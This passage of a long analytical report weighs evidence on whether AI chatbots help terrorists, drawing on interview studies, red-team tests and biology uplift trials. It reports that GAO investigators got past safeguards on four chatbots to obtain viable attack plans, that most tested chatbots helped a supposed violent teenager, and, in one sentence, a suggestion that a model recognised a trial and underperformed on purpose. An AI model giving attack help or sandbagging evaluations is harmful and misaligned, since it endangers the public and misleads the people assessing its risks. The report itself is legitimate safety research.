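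Publicity about the study sometimes obscures its limits. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and Juelich does not claim that AI made possible any attack that would not otherwise have happened. Former members described practical gains, but they were recalling events from a year or more before and may have credited AI with improvements that came from experience. Because access was restricted, some may have known the chatbots only through the answers that commanders passed down. The 27 interviewees had all left the group and agreed to talk, so they are not a random sample of its members. The study also does not test whether the same methods would work against current safeguards.

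None of this gives much reason to doubt the main finding. Interviewees from rival factions independently described dedicated units and outside trainers, and so many people are unlikely to have misremembered that. The claims about better results are weaker because they need a comparison with what the group would have achieved without AI.

Attack statistics don't provide that comparison. The Islamic State's faction went from 20 attacks in 2024 to 92 in 2025, with 384 deaths, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. The group had been using AI since 2023, so anyone who attributes the increase to AI also has to explain why there were only 20 attacks in 2024. Recruitment, captured weapons, a change of strategy or weaker opposition from the army could each produce an increase of that size.

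The number of AI-assisted attacks a study finds depends heavily on which regions it covers. If AI played some part in just a quarter of that faction's attacks in 2025, it was involved in 23 attacks that year, about twice as many as all the plots ICCT found in Europe and North America in nearly two years. Nobody knows the actual fraction, but a count limited to rich countries, where the police and press are active, could miss most of the misuse.

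### Has AI changed terrorism gradually or sharply?

Until Juelich's study appeared, many specialists thought terrorists were adopting AI slowly. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) described a "relatively slow adoption rate" and set out to explain it. At the other extreme, the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors jihadist media, included the phrase "New Era of Terrorism" in the title of its own AI study, according to its press release. Juelich found that adoption was faster, more extensive and more systematic than earlier work had suggested, which is strong evidence that it was not slow everywhere.

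Much of the disagreement comes from using different sources. Broekaert and Clarke studied what supporters of the Islamic State wrote in its online channels up to April 2026, excluding private chats. They found propaganda, translation, a good deal of speculation about attacks, and no proof that the speculation had led to any. They also observed that supporters usually try a technology first and the organisation approves it later. Juelich's interviewees described the reverse, with operatives linked to the organisation teaching commanders in person from 2023 onwards, which someone reading public channels could not see. Both accounts can be true of the same movement, but given the second, quiet channels are not good evidence of slow adoption.

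Fast adoption doesn't mean a large effect. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They argue that terrorist groups prefer methods they know will work, because the groups operate under pressure and failure can destroy them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Much of the information a chatbot gives is already online, and attacks often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad organisation, which advice cannot fix. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors".

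Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view by studying how the Islamic State adopted earlier technologies. In their account, adoption begins with clumsy experiments, moves on to refinement, and may then reach a breakthrough before governments respond. They think AI has so far sped up existing practices without changing how terrorists operate. They argue that AI raises the severity of the worst cases but only moderately raises that of the likelier ones, and they add that small gains can build up into large effects.

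The gradual view is weak because it describes the early part of a curve. In Broekaert and Clarke's own model, the years before a breakthrough would look much like 2025 and 2026. They quote Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, another terrorism analyst, admitting that he dismissed early warnings about drones because analysts imagined terrorists would use them as governments did. The Islamic State instead adapted small commercial drones. But the same model would also fit a technology that never got beyond its clumsy phase, so it can't be used to predict which way AI will go.

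European security services have seen no sharp change so far. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". This is evidence that AI had not caused an obvious surge, but most of the reports came out in 2025, before several of the cases above. They also cover countries with few attacks, where it would be hard to tell if attackers had become more capable.

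The two camps overlap. Clara Broekaert co-wrote both the article on the "surge" and the paper on gradual change. Byman, who co-wrote the cautious CSIS brief, credited Boko Haram with using AI to "make itself more deadly" in his editor's note for Juelich's article. That claim goes further than Juelich's study, which did not measure the effect. The evidence suggests that the use of AI has spread quickly, at least in some groups, but any effect on the number of deaths remains unmeasured.

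### AI in a plot and AI making the difference

To establish uplift in a single case, an investigator would have to show that the chatbot gave a usable answer, that the attacker relied on it, that the attacker could not have found it elsewhere in time, and that the attack would otherwise have failed or killed fewer people. According to the CSIS brief, the accused in the Delhi case used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon. ChatGPT may have added something the videos lacked, or the videos might have been enough. The charge sheet does not have to resolve this question to establish guilt.

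A chatbot can also lower an attacker's chance of success. It may give wrong answers, and it leaves a written record that a company can flag and police can read. In Vienna, investigators found mainly these logs. Whether AI raises the success rate overall depends on how many plotters it helps and how many it exposes, and known cases overrepresent the plotters it exposes.

Even with perfect records, there are too few plots to show whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed. In the hypothetical pathway A from the first section, AI raises the success rate of a simple attack from 20% to 25%. Twelve plots would produce an average of 2.4 successes at the lower rate and 3 at the higher one, so the results would look the same. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,100 plots with AI and 1,100 without. At the EU's rate of 45 attacks a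 year, that would take about half a century. Although the increase would be this hard to detect, in pathway A it causes 25 additional deaths a year.

A small effect can matter just as much in a real armed group. If AI had made the attacks of the Islamic State's Nigerian faction a little over 4% deadlier in 2025, about 16 of the 384 deaths would be due to AI. That is as many deaths as START's database of ideological chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks records worldwide in an average year. No evidence shows an effect this large, but none of the studies could have detected one.

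The cases provide less evidence about the rarest attacks. Broekaert and Clarke describe AI-directed mass-casualty plots as "largely unrealized", which would be expected for a time even if AI had made them more likely. If attempts occur on average once every twenty years, as on the hypothetical pathway B, the chance of seeing none in 22 months is about 91%. If AI had made attempts ten times as frequent, that chance would still be 40%. The lack of such plots since the start of 2025 is therefore some evidence against a very large increase in attempts, but almost none against a doubling.

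Attackers' motives may also be changing. Sprinzak argued in 1998 that most terrorists want public sympathy and would lose it through mass slaughter. The CSIS brief makes the same point about most groups but describes nihilistic individuals and cults as a greater concern, because they have no supporters to lose. Cook reports that investigators from nine European countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to one such online network in the summer of 2026. The number of web addresses is a poor guide to how many people are willing to kill, and the attacks Cook describes are stabbings and murder plots, which are far smaller in scale than pathway B.

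Boko Haram is in some ways a more informative case. It had money, trained staff, access to the leading chatbots and, by some members' accounts, an earlier interest in mass-casualty weapons, yet it used its AI units for conventional warfare. It is unclear from the interviews whether the group found mass-casualty weapons too difficult or saw no need for them while conventional attacks were working. If it found them too difficult, better AI might change its choice.

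## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

Testers can ask the chatbots used in real plots for the same kind of help and check the answers, though nobody can rerun a plot without the chatbot to see what it contributed. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got a feasible attack plan from each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

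Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked for the study as her party's senior member on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November. By then Hassan was due to take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, and she said one of her first hearings there would be on AI risks (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Associated Press).

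### One attempt at each chatbot

The investigators consulted experts and chose two conventional scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic harm. They picked the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The published results identify the platforms only by letter, so readers cannot tell which chatbot produced which plan.

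The requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, and the investigators bypassed them every time. They then worked out with experts which parts of the plans they could safely verify, and checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. One of those experts commanded a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Mascaro reports that site visits revealed some mistakes about the physical surroundings, but GAO still judged the information viable.

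"Viable" is a judgement about a written plan. The investigators did not have to obtain anything, stay calm under pressure or avoid the police. Byman and Subrahmanian's point that attacks often fail because of stress and inexperience also applies to people with good plans.

ABC News also notes that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. If their chance of success had been 50% each time, they would have succeeded on all four platforms about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence that people like these investigators can usually get past the safeguards, but not that they always can. It is weaker evidence about a typical plotter, because the investigators knew the common ways around safeguards. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A single success is still enough to show what Goldstein and Sastry call plausibility, and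 GAO had one on every platform.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify the findings. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works on safety with each release.

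Google's point is partly fair, since models change every few months. But the public was using these platforms when GAO tested them, and an attacker who knew as much as the testers could presumably have got the same plans. Only repeating the test would show whether the changes have worked. Outsiders can't judge that from the published report, because GAO removed the specifics to prevent misuse, although it shared its findings with companies that asked.

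### From weeks to hours

According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. On this account, they mainly saved the investigators time. That fits the view of sceptics who expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. Adam Hadley, who runs the counterterrorism non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, describes the sceptics' argument and agrees with nearly all of it in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), though the article is otherwise alarmed.

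Saving attackers time can still make successful attacks more likely. Suppose an attack takes 20 weeks to prepare, including four weeks of finding and organising information, and each week there is a 5% chance that the attacker gives up or the police step in. About 36% of such plots would last the full 20 weeks. If a chatbot reduced the four weeks to a few hours, about 44% would last the remaining 16. Nearly a quarter more plots would end in an attack, although none of the attacks would be more effective. On the hypothetical pathway A from the first section, that would mean about 23 extra deaths a year.

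These numbers are invented, and the gain could easily be smaller. An attacker who gathers information while saving money or looking for accomplices may not finish any sooner. In the example, the gain also disappears if chat logs expose a little under one in five of the plots that would otherwise go ahead.

The gain could also be larger, because some people who would never spend a month on research might spend an evening with a chatbot and then attempt an attack. Hadley gives most weight to people of this kind, who radicalise themselves, and argues that small nudges and encouragement add up over a long conversation. These extra attempts may be the most important effect of saving time, but GAO's test could not detect them because its investigators were not potential attackers.

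### Ten chatbots and a supposed teenager

In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots using accounts in the names of 13-year-old boys. They tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The questions contained clues that the user was interested in violence. Unlike GAO's investigators, who had been trying to defeat the safeguards, the Center and CNN were mostly testing whether a chatbot would notice an apparently dangerous child and refuse to help.

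The Center and CNN reported that the chatbots gave actionable help in about 75% of responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, including 97% for Meta AI and 100% for Perplexity. The exceptions were Snapchat's My AI and Claude. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, which it did in 76% of responses.

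OpenAI disputed the study, and Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described its scope and statistical rigour as limited. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the ten chatbots gave just over 700 responses, or about 70 each. With 70 independent responses, a measured rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, though responses to the same scenario are not really independent. The order of chatbots in the middle of the ranking may therefore be partly luck, but the rates for Perplexity and Meta AI are much too high for luck to explain.

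Deciding what counts as help is a more serious difficulty. Some of the answers that Security Management describes contained public information, such as maps. A chatbot should not give a map to a child who seems to be planning violence, and the study is good evidence that many chatbots would. But the child could have found the map in seconds, so the 75% measures how often the chatbots behaved badly and can't be used to estimate how many extra attacks would result.

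### A third of the responses, not of the models

Tech Against Terrorism published its own benchmark, a standard set of test questions, on 1 July 2026. A third of the responses gave useful help, according to its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The German broadcaster DW gives the figure as 32% of more than 2,300 requests. Some news reports say instead that a third of the models gave useful help. Hadley reports another result that may have caused the confusion. Nine of the 27 models, exactly a third, gave accurate operational detail about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons at least once.

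The researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model. Each response answered a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to get past a refusal. The questions covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. About 57% of the responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model first refused but then gave the content anyway.

Both Hadley and the press release describe these results as a minimum, because a real user could persist. They are right about persistence, but other choices in the test's design raised the average. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the models tested, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of questions and all of that compliance counted as useful help, leaving the two out would lower the average from 32% to about 27%. The wording of the questions mattered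 even more. When the researchers changed only the user's stated reason for asking, compliance with the same requests ranged from 17% to 42%, so a different mix of wordings would have produced a different average.

The average also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Anyone can download 23 of the 27 models, but most of the public uses a few commercial chatbots. The figure of a third of responses therefore does not measure the share of would-be attackers who would get help.

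| Test | Systems | What the testers did | Result | Comparison with other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, spring 2026 | 4 chatbots | One sustained attempt on each, bypassing safeguards | Feasible plans from all 4 | None |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, late 2025 | 10 chatbots | 18 scenarios, more than 700 responses | Help in about 75% of responses | None |
| Tech Against Terrorism, published July 2026 | 27 models | Single questions, nearly 2,500 responses | Useful help in about a third of responses | Equivalent web searches |

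In October, Tech Against Terrorism reported on a later run that did count models. Three in five of more than 130 models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". With hundreds of questions, that is a very strict standard. A model with a 0.3% chance of giving such an answer to each of 300 questions would fail about 59% of the time. The rise from "a third" in July to "three in five" in October is therefore not evidence that models got worse.

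Under the strict rule, a model fails if it gives one detailed answer about mass killing, even if people would rarely ask for it or manage to use it. The rule is defensible if one answer could contribute to a massacre, and it resembles the severity-first rules that Gasiola and colleagues describe. A regulator who cared about the total number of attacks would also want to know how often the model helps with ordinary violence.

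### How well the safeguards held

Claude did comparatively well in the two tests that used straightforward questions, refusing the supposed teenager most of the time and ranking among the safest models in the July benchmark. But GAO got a feasible plan from all four chatbots, including Claude. A model can evidently refuse ordinary users at a high rate and still fail against a tester who keeps trying.

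How much this weakness matters depends on who the attackers are. A safeguard that stops people who give up after one refusal could prevent a good deal of impulsive violence, even if it does little against units like Boko Haram's. If most simple attacks come from impulsive people, raising the refusal rate of the worst chatbots may save more lives than making the best ones harder to bypass. None of the three tests measured how many real attackers give up after a refusal, so they can't be used to choose between these approaches.

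Safeguards were also uneven across subjects. In the July benchmark, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third in some other categories of weapon. Hadley suspects that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. According to the press release, government reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. GAO's scenarios were both conventional, so its results don't show how well the stronger safeguards that some developers apply to chemical and biological requests work. Together, the tests are fairly strong evidence that developers could do much more about conventional attacks. Whether they should do so before addressing rarer and deadlier attacks depends on how much harm it would prevent, which requires an estimate of uplift.

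### Why uplift needs a comparison

GAO's test can't show how much the chatbots improved the chance of producing a feasible plan in 12 hours, because no team did the work without AI. GAO could have given four more teams the same assignments and the same 12 hours, but only a search engine. If all four had also produced feasible plans, the chatbots would have added nothing to that chance, whereas if all four had failed, the chatbots would have made a large difference. GAO's "weeks or months" is an estimate of how long people would need without AI.

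Such a comparison would also need more than a few teams. If four teams succeeded with AI and none succeeded without it, the difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but it would not pass if one team succeeded without AI.

Tech Against Terrorism came closest to a proper comparison. Its researchers had software run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person might find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond the search results at least once. Comparing the models with web searches is an advantage over the other two tests, but it only compares the information in two sets of text. A better answer raises an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker can use it and the missing information was what held them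 back. To find out, researchers would have to give people a harmless version of the task, with and without AI, and see how many complete it.

The right comparison also depends on whose safeguard is being judged. For AI as a whole, the alternative is a search engine or a library, but for a single company it also includes every other chatbot. GAO got feasible plans from four competing products, so perfect safeguards on only one of them might have prevented almost no harm. If all four companies made the same improvement, an attacker would have far fewer alternatives. This is a good argument for Hadley's proposal that governments agree on common pre-release tests for terrorist misuse.

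## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

In biology, researchers have run the kind of comparison that the chatbot tests lacked. In an uplift trial, they recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and assign them to two groups, ideally at random. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use an AI model. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time, and graders who don't know who had AI score the results. The difference between the groups' scores is the estimated uplift.

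The task in these trials can be a written plan or practical work in a laboratory. Four broad kinds of bottleneck stop would-be attackers: written knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, and organisation, which includes money, time and secrecy. A written plan mainly tests knowledge and, to some extent, organisation. Laboratory work also tests hands-on skill. If a lack of that skill stops nearly everyone, an AI model could greatly improve people's plans and still hardly change how many of them succeed.

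### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

Two studies from January 2024 found that AI helped little. RAND, a US research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. Experts rated the two sets of plans about equally viable (p = 0.64), according to the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The chatbots dated from summer 2023, and their safeguards were on. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores slightly, more for the biologists than for the students, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

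Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with newer models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some could use a version of Claude without safeguards. Those with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's capability threshold for such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution, according to its *System Card* (2025).

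Anthropic's trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A trial with nine people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about as large as the gap between an average person and someone in the top tenth. The direction of Anthropic's result is believable, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because a real attacker needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

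### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, might be less of a barrier than many had suggested, though eight people were too few to establish that.

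*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled an advanced procedure in virology, and nobody taught them how to do it. Half of them, 77 people chosen at random, could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet. The models, which included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

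The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

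The researchers also analysed all five tasks together, using a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped at all. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, whether or not they finished. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, though it would be stronger if the researchers had planned the pooled analysis beforehand.

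This gain may not compound along a chain of tasks. In the same statistical model, the estimated gain for the three central tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the tasks were independent and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. One likely reason for the difference is that the tasks are not independent, since a careful and persistent person will tend to do better at all of them.

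Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much AI would help. A researcher at METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, helped run the trial and concluded that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

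In some ways the trial was easier than a real project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single piece of work. But unlike a determined attacker, they could not study between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks.

### Why good answers did not produce more successes

AI helped novices far more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study that used eight sets of biology problems and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

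Hands-on skill may not fully explain the contrast with Active Site's result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The 2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If those mistakes held novices back, later trials could find more uplift, and a null result from 2025 is less reassuring about current models. Novices may still fail to follow correct advice successfully, so only a new laboratory trial can show how much has changed.

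Novices also failed to use the models' full abilities. Zhang found that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. People may learn to ask better questions, and their skill at asking would matter less if software did more of the work by itself. METR warns that trials could underestimate real-world effects for this reason, but no one yet knows whether they do.

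### The July 2026 study of written plans

Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, wanted researchers to decide what counts as uplift before starting a trial. Their Threshold Exceedance Criteria define who qualifies as a novice, which attacks are in scope, and how much better plans made with AI must be than plans made without it. Novices in biology needed to have taken at least one college-level life sciences course but not finished a degree in the field. The attacks in scope were meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

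The study had 527 participants across the four CBRN fields, 139 of them in biology. Of these, 49 wrote a plan with an unnamed, unreleased model, and 90 wrote one with only a search engine. The next day, 45 of the 90 revised their plans with the model's help. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the model raised at least one score by a tenth of its scale or more, and the gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for plans written with AI from the start and for plans revised with it. In biology, the model did not meet this test on any score. It met the test in one of the other three fields, but not when the researchers retested it with added safeguards.

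The test is demanding, so failing it does not mean the model gave no help. Even before the correction for multiple comparisons, groups of 49 and 90 are only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The study can still detect much smaller effects than Anthropic's trial could, and it would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one Anthropic described.

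The two trials used different models, participants and grading scales, any of which could explain their different results. Gupta and colleagues also found that the quality of a model's instruction does not reliably predict uplift. Experts rated the instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology cases, but the plans were not materially better.

### Was the early concern justified?

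In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They wrote that researchers need a sound account of how a model would increase the risk, and a rigorous way to test that account, to show that it does. They judged the existing studies too speculative or too weak in method, and wanted better research because later models might be more capable.

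This was a fair judgement of the evidence at the time. The RAND and OpenAI studies had found no significant uplift, and many other tests measured a model's knowledge without having anyone use the model. But small studies with null results could not show that the risk was negligible either.

The critique's argument about written knowledge has since become much weaker. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. By June 2025, models had passed the expert baselines on many written biology tests, though Ho and Berg (2025) questioned how much those tests revealed about the danger from amateurs in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Zhang's results show that novices can benefit from this knowledge, at least in tasks done on a computer.

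Peppin and colleagues' view has held up better on laboratory work. The largest trial found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed the central tasks, though the models in it are now more than a year old. In their review of the evidence, Anterola and colleagues similarly find large gains in access to information but low and uncertain gains across the whole process of making a weapon. The gains don't rise steadily from one model to the next, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that one apparent drop might have occurred because a model recognised the trial and underperformed. If models do this, a low score is weaker evidence of safety.

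Waiting for firm proof also has drawbacks. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests. Safeguards also take months to build, so METR advises companies to develop them before a trial shows an urgent need. This advice is sensible if the company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but it helps much less with a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back.

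### Helping novices and helping experts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI could increase biological risk. It could lower barriers, so that people with little training can do what experts already do. It could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts do things nobody can do now. In the expected-harm formula, lower barriers mostly increase the number of attempts and the chance of success, while a higher ceiling increases the harm from each success. The forum is an industry body, and its brief collects experts' concerns but does not measure either effect.

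Most of the trials above test whether AI lowers barriers for novices. METR explains that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. The available results for experts come from written work, and researchers do not seem to have published a laboratory trial with them. In one of Anthropic's 2026 trials, PhD-level biologists averaged 0.64 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully viable.

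This gap is serious because, if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the deadliest bioterrorist on record was a government scientist. Aum Shinrikyo also recruited trained scientists. Such people already have much of the hands-on skill that the novices lacked, so better information might help them more. But there are far fewer of them than novices, and they may need less help. The trials cannot show whether AI would add more expected harm by helping trained scientists or by helping novices.

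AI agents, which can plan and carry out many steps of a job with little supervision, make the question more pressing. Some can operate biological tools, which are specialised AI systems that analyse or design biological material. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents do not lower barriers equally because agents still struggle with physical laboratory work. On this argument, well-funded groups with suitable facilities are a more plausible near-term concern than lone novices.

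Tests of agents partly support this view. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, agents matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures and had mixed results on more creative work, but they could not do the whole job. In June 2026, RAND assessed how well seven agents could choose biological tools and studied how the agents used two of those tools. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether agents can rebuild tools whose developers have withheld some details. If they can, withholding details will offer less protection. None of these tests measures how much an agent would help a particular kind of attacker.

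Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on skill, which would make the Active Site result a poor guide even to what novices could do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request may need less skill, but somebody still has to provide it, since people built the laboratory, kept it supplied and dealt with some of the breakdowns. Turner notes that the research does not show that novices could do dangerous work this way.

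Trials with novices therefore still cover one important concern, that many untrained people can use a chatbot, but they no longer cover the main concern by themselves. Researchers would also need to test novices using agents, and trained people or small teams using the same tools.

### From uplift to feasibility

The trials are reasonable evidence that a lone novice's chance of succeeding at a biological attack is low, at least with the AI models of mid-2025. Active Site's 153 participants had a laboratory and materials, but only nine completed the central tasks. An attack would involve more than those tasks, so the chance of success for people with similar skills, time and tools must be lower than the trial's 5% to 7%.

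How much lower is unknown, and the ranking in the first section's example depended on whether pathway B succeeded 1% or 0.01% of the time. The graders in the July 2026 study estimated the chance that an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties would succeed. For biology plans written or revised with AI, the lowest of several averages of their estimates was 2.6%. But nobody carried out the plans, and an expert who reads a plan and picks a number between 0% and 100% can't reliably tell 1% from 0.01%. An attack that injures a hundred people is also much less severe than one that kills a million.

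Ranking attacks by feasibility would also require comparable evidence about simple attacks, which the chatbot tests do not provide. The historical record shows that conventional attacks are easier, but a developer cannot tell from that whether its model adds more to the success rate of a shooting or of a biological attack.

Uplift in a laboratory also does not translate directly into more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

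## Estimates of the risk from a lone attacker causing an epidemic

Laboratory trials measure what people can do with AI, but governments and developers also want to know how many lives are at stake. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a simple model to estimate the second from the first. The report, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, covers one misuse pathway, in which a single person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It excludes accidents and attacks by states or larger groups.

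Righetti picked this pathway because an epidemic could kill far more people than most other attacks, and because trained scientists and moderately funded groups may already be capable of causing one, so AI would add less to their chances than to a novice's. Even if AI helps novices more, they aren't necessarily the most dangerous attackers overall. Some critics think lone attackers get too much attention, but that can't be resolved from the report because it has no estimate for groups.

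### From capable people to expected deaths

The model's six inputs fit into the three terms of the expected-harm formula. The number of attempts depends on how many people could carry out the attack and what share of them would try in a given year. The other two terms are the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. The model excludes hopeless attempts because Righetti counts only people who could do the work. Without AI, the central estimates are about 89,000 capable people worldwide, roughly a 1% chance each year that one of them attacks, and a one-in-five chance that the attack causes an epidemic.

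The version with AI describes hypothetical future systems before anyone adds safeguards. Righetti supposes that a randomised trial has found that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. (The Active Site trial found no such gain with the models of mid-2025, though its participants and tasks were different.)

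Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, then reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. In each of Righetti's cells in the table, the middle figure is the median, and Righetti sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the first figure and a 5% chance that it is above the third. For the reviewers, each figure is the group's median answer.

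| | Without AI (5th, 50th, 95th percentile) | With AI (5th, 50th, 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of an epidemic per year** | | |
| Righetti | 0.02%, 0.15%, 1.4% | 0.15%, 1.0%, 13% |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% | 0.1%, 0.6%, 3.3% |
| The six experts | 0.01%, 0.2%, 1% | 0.08%, 0.6%, 4.3% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | |
| Righetti | 146, 2,000, 35,000 | 1,200, 14,000, 305,000 |
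| All 11 reviewers | 100, 2,000, 68,000 | 550, 8,000, 250,000 |
| The six experts | 58, 5,000, 237,000 | 500, 7,000, 550,000 |

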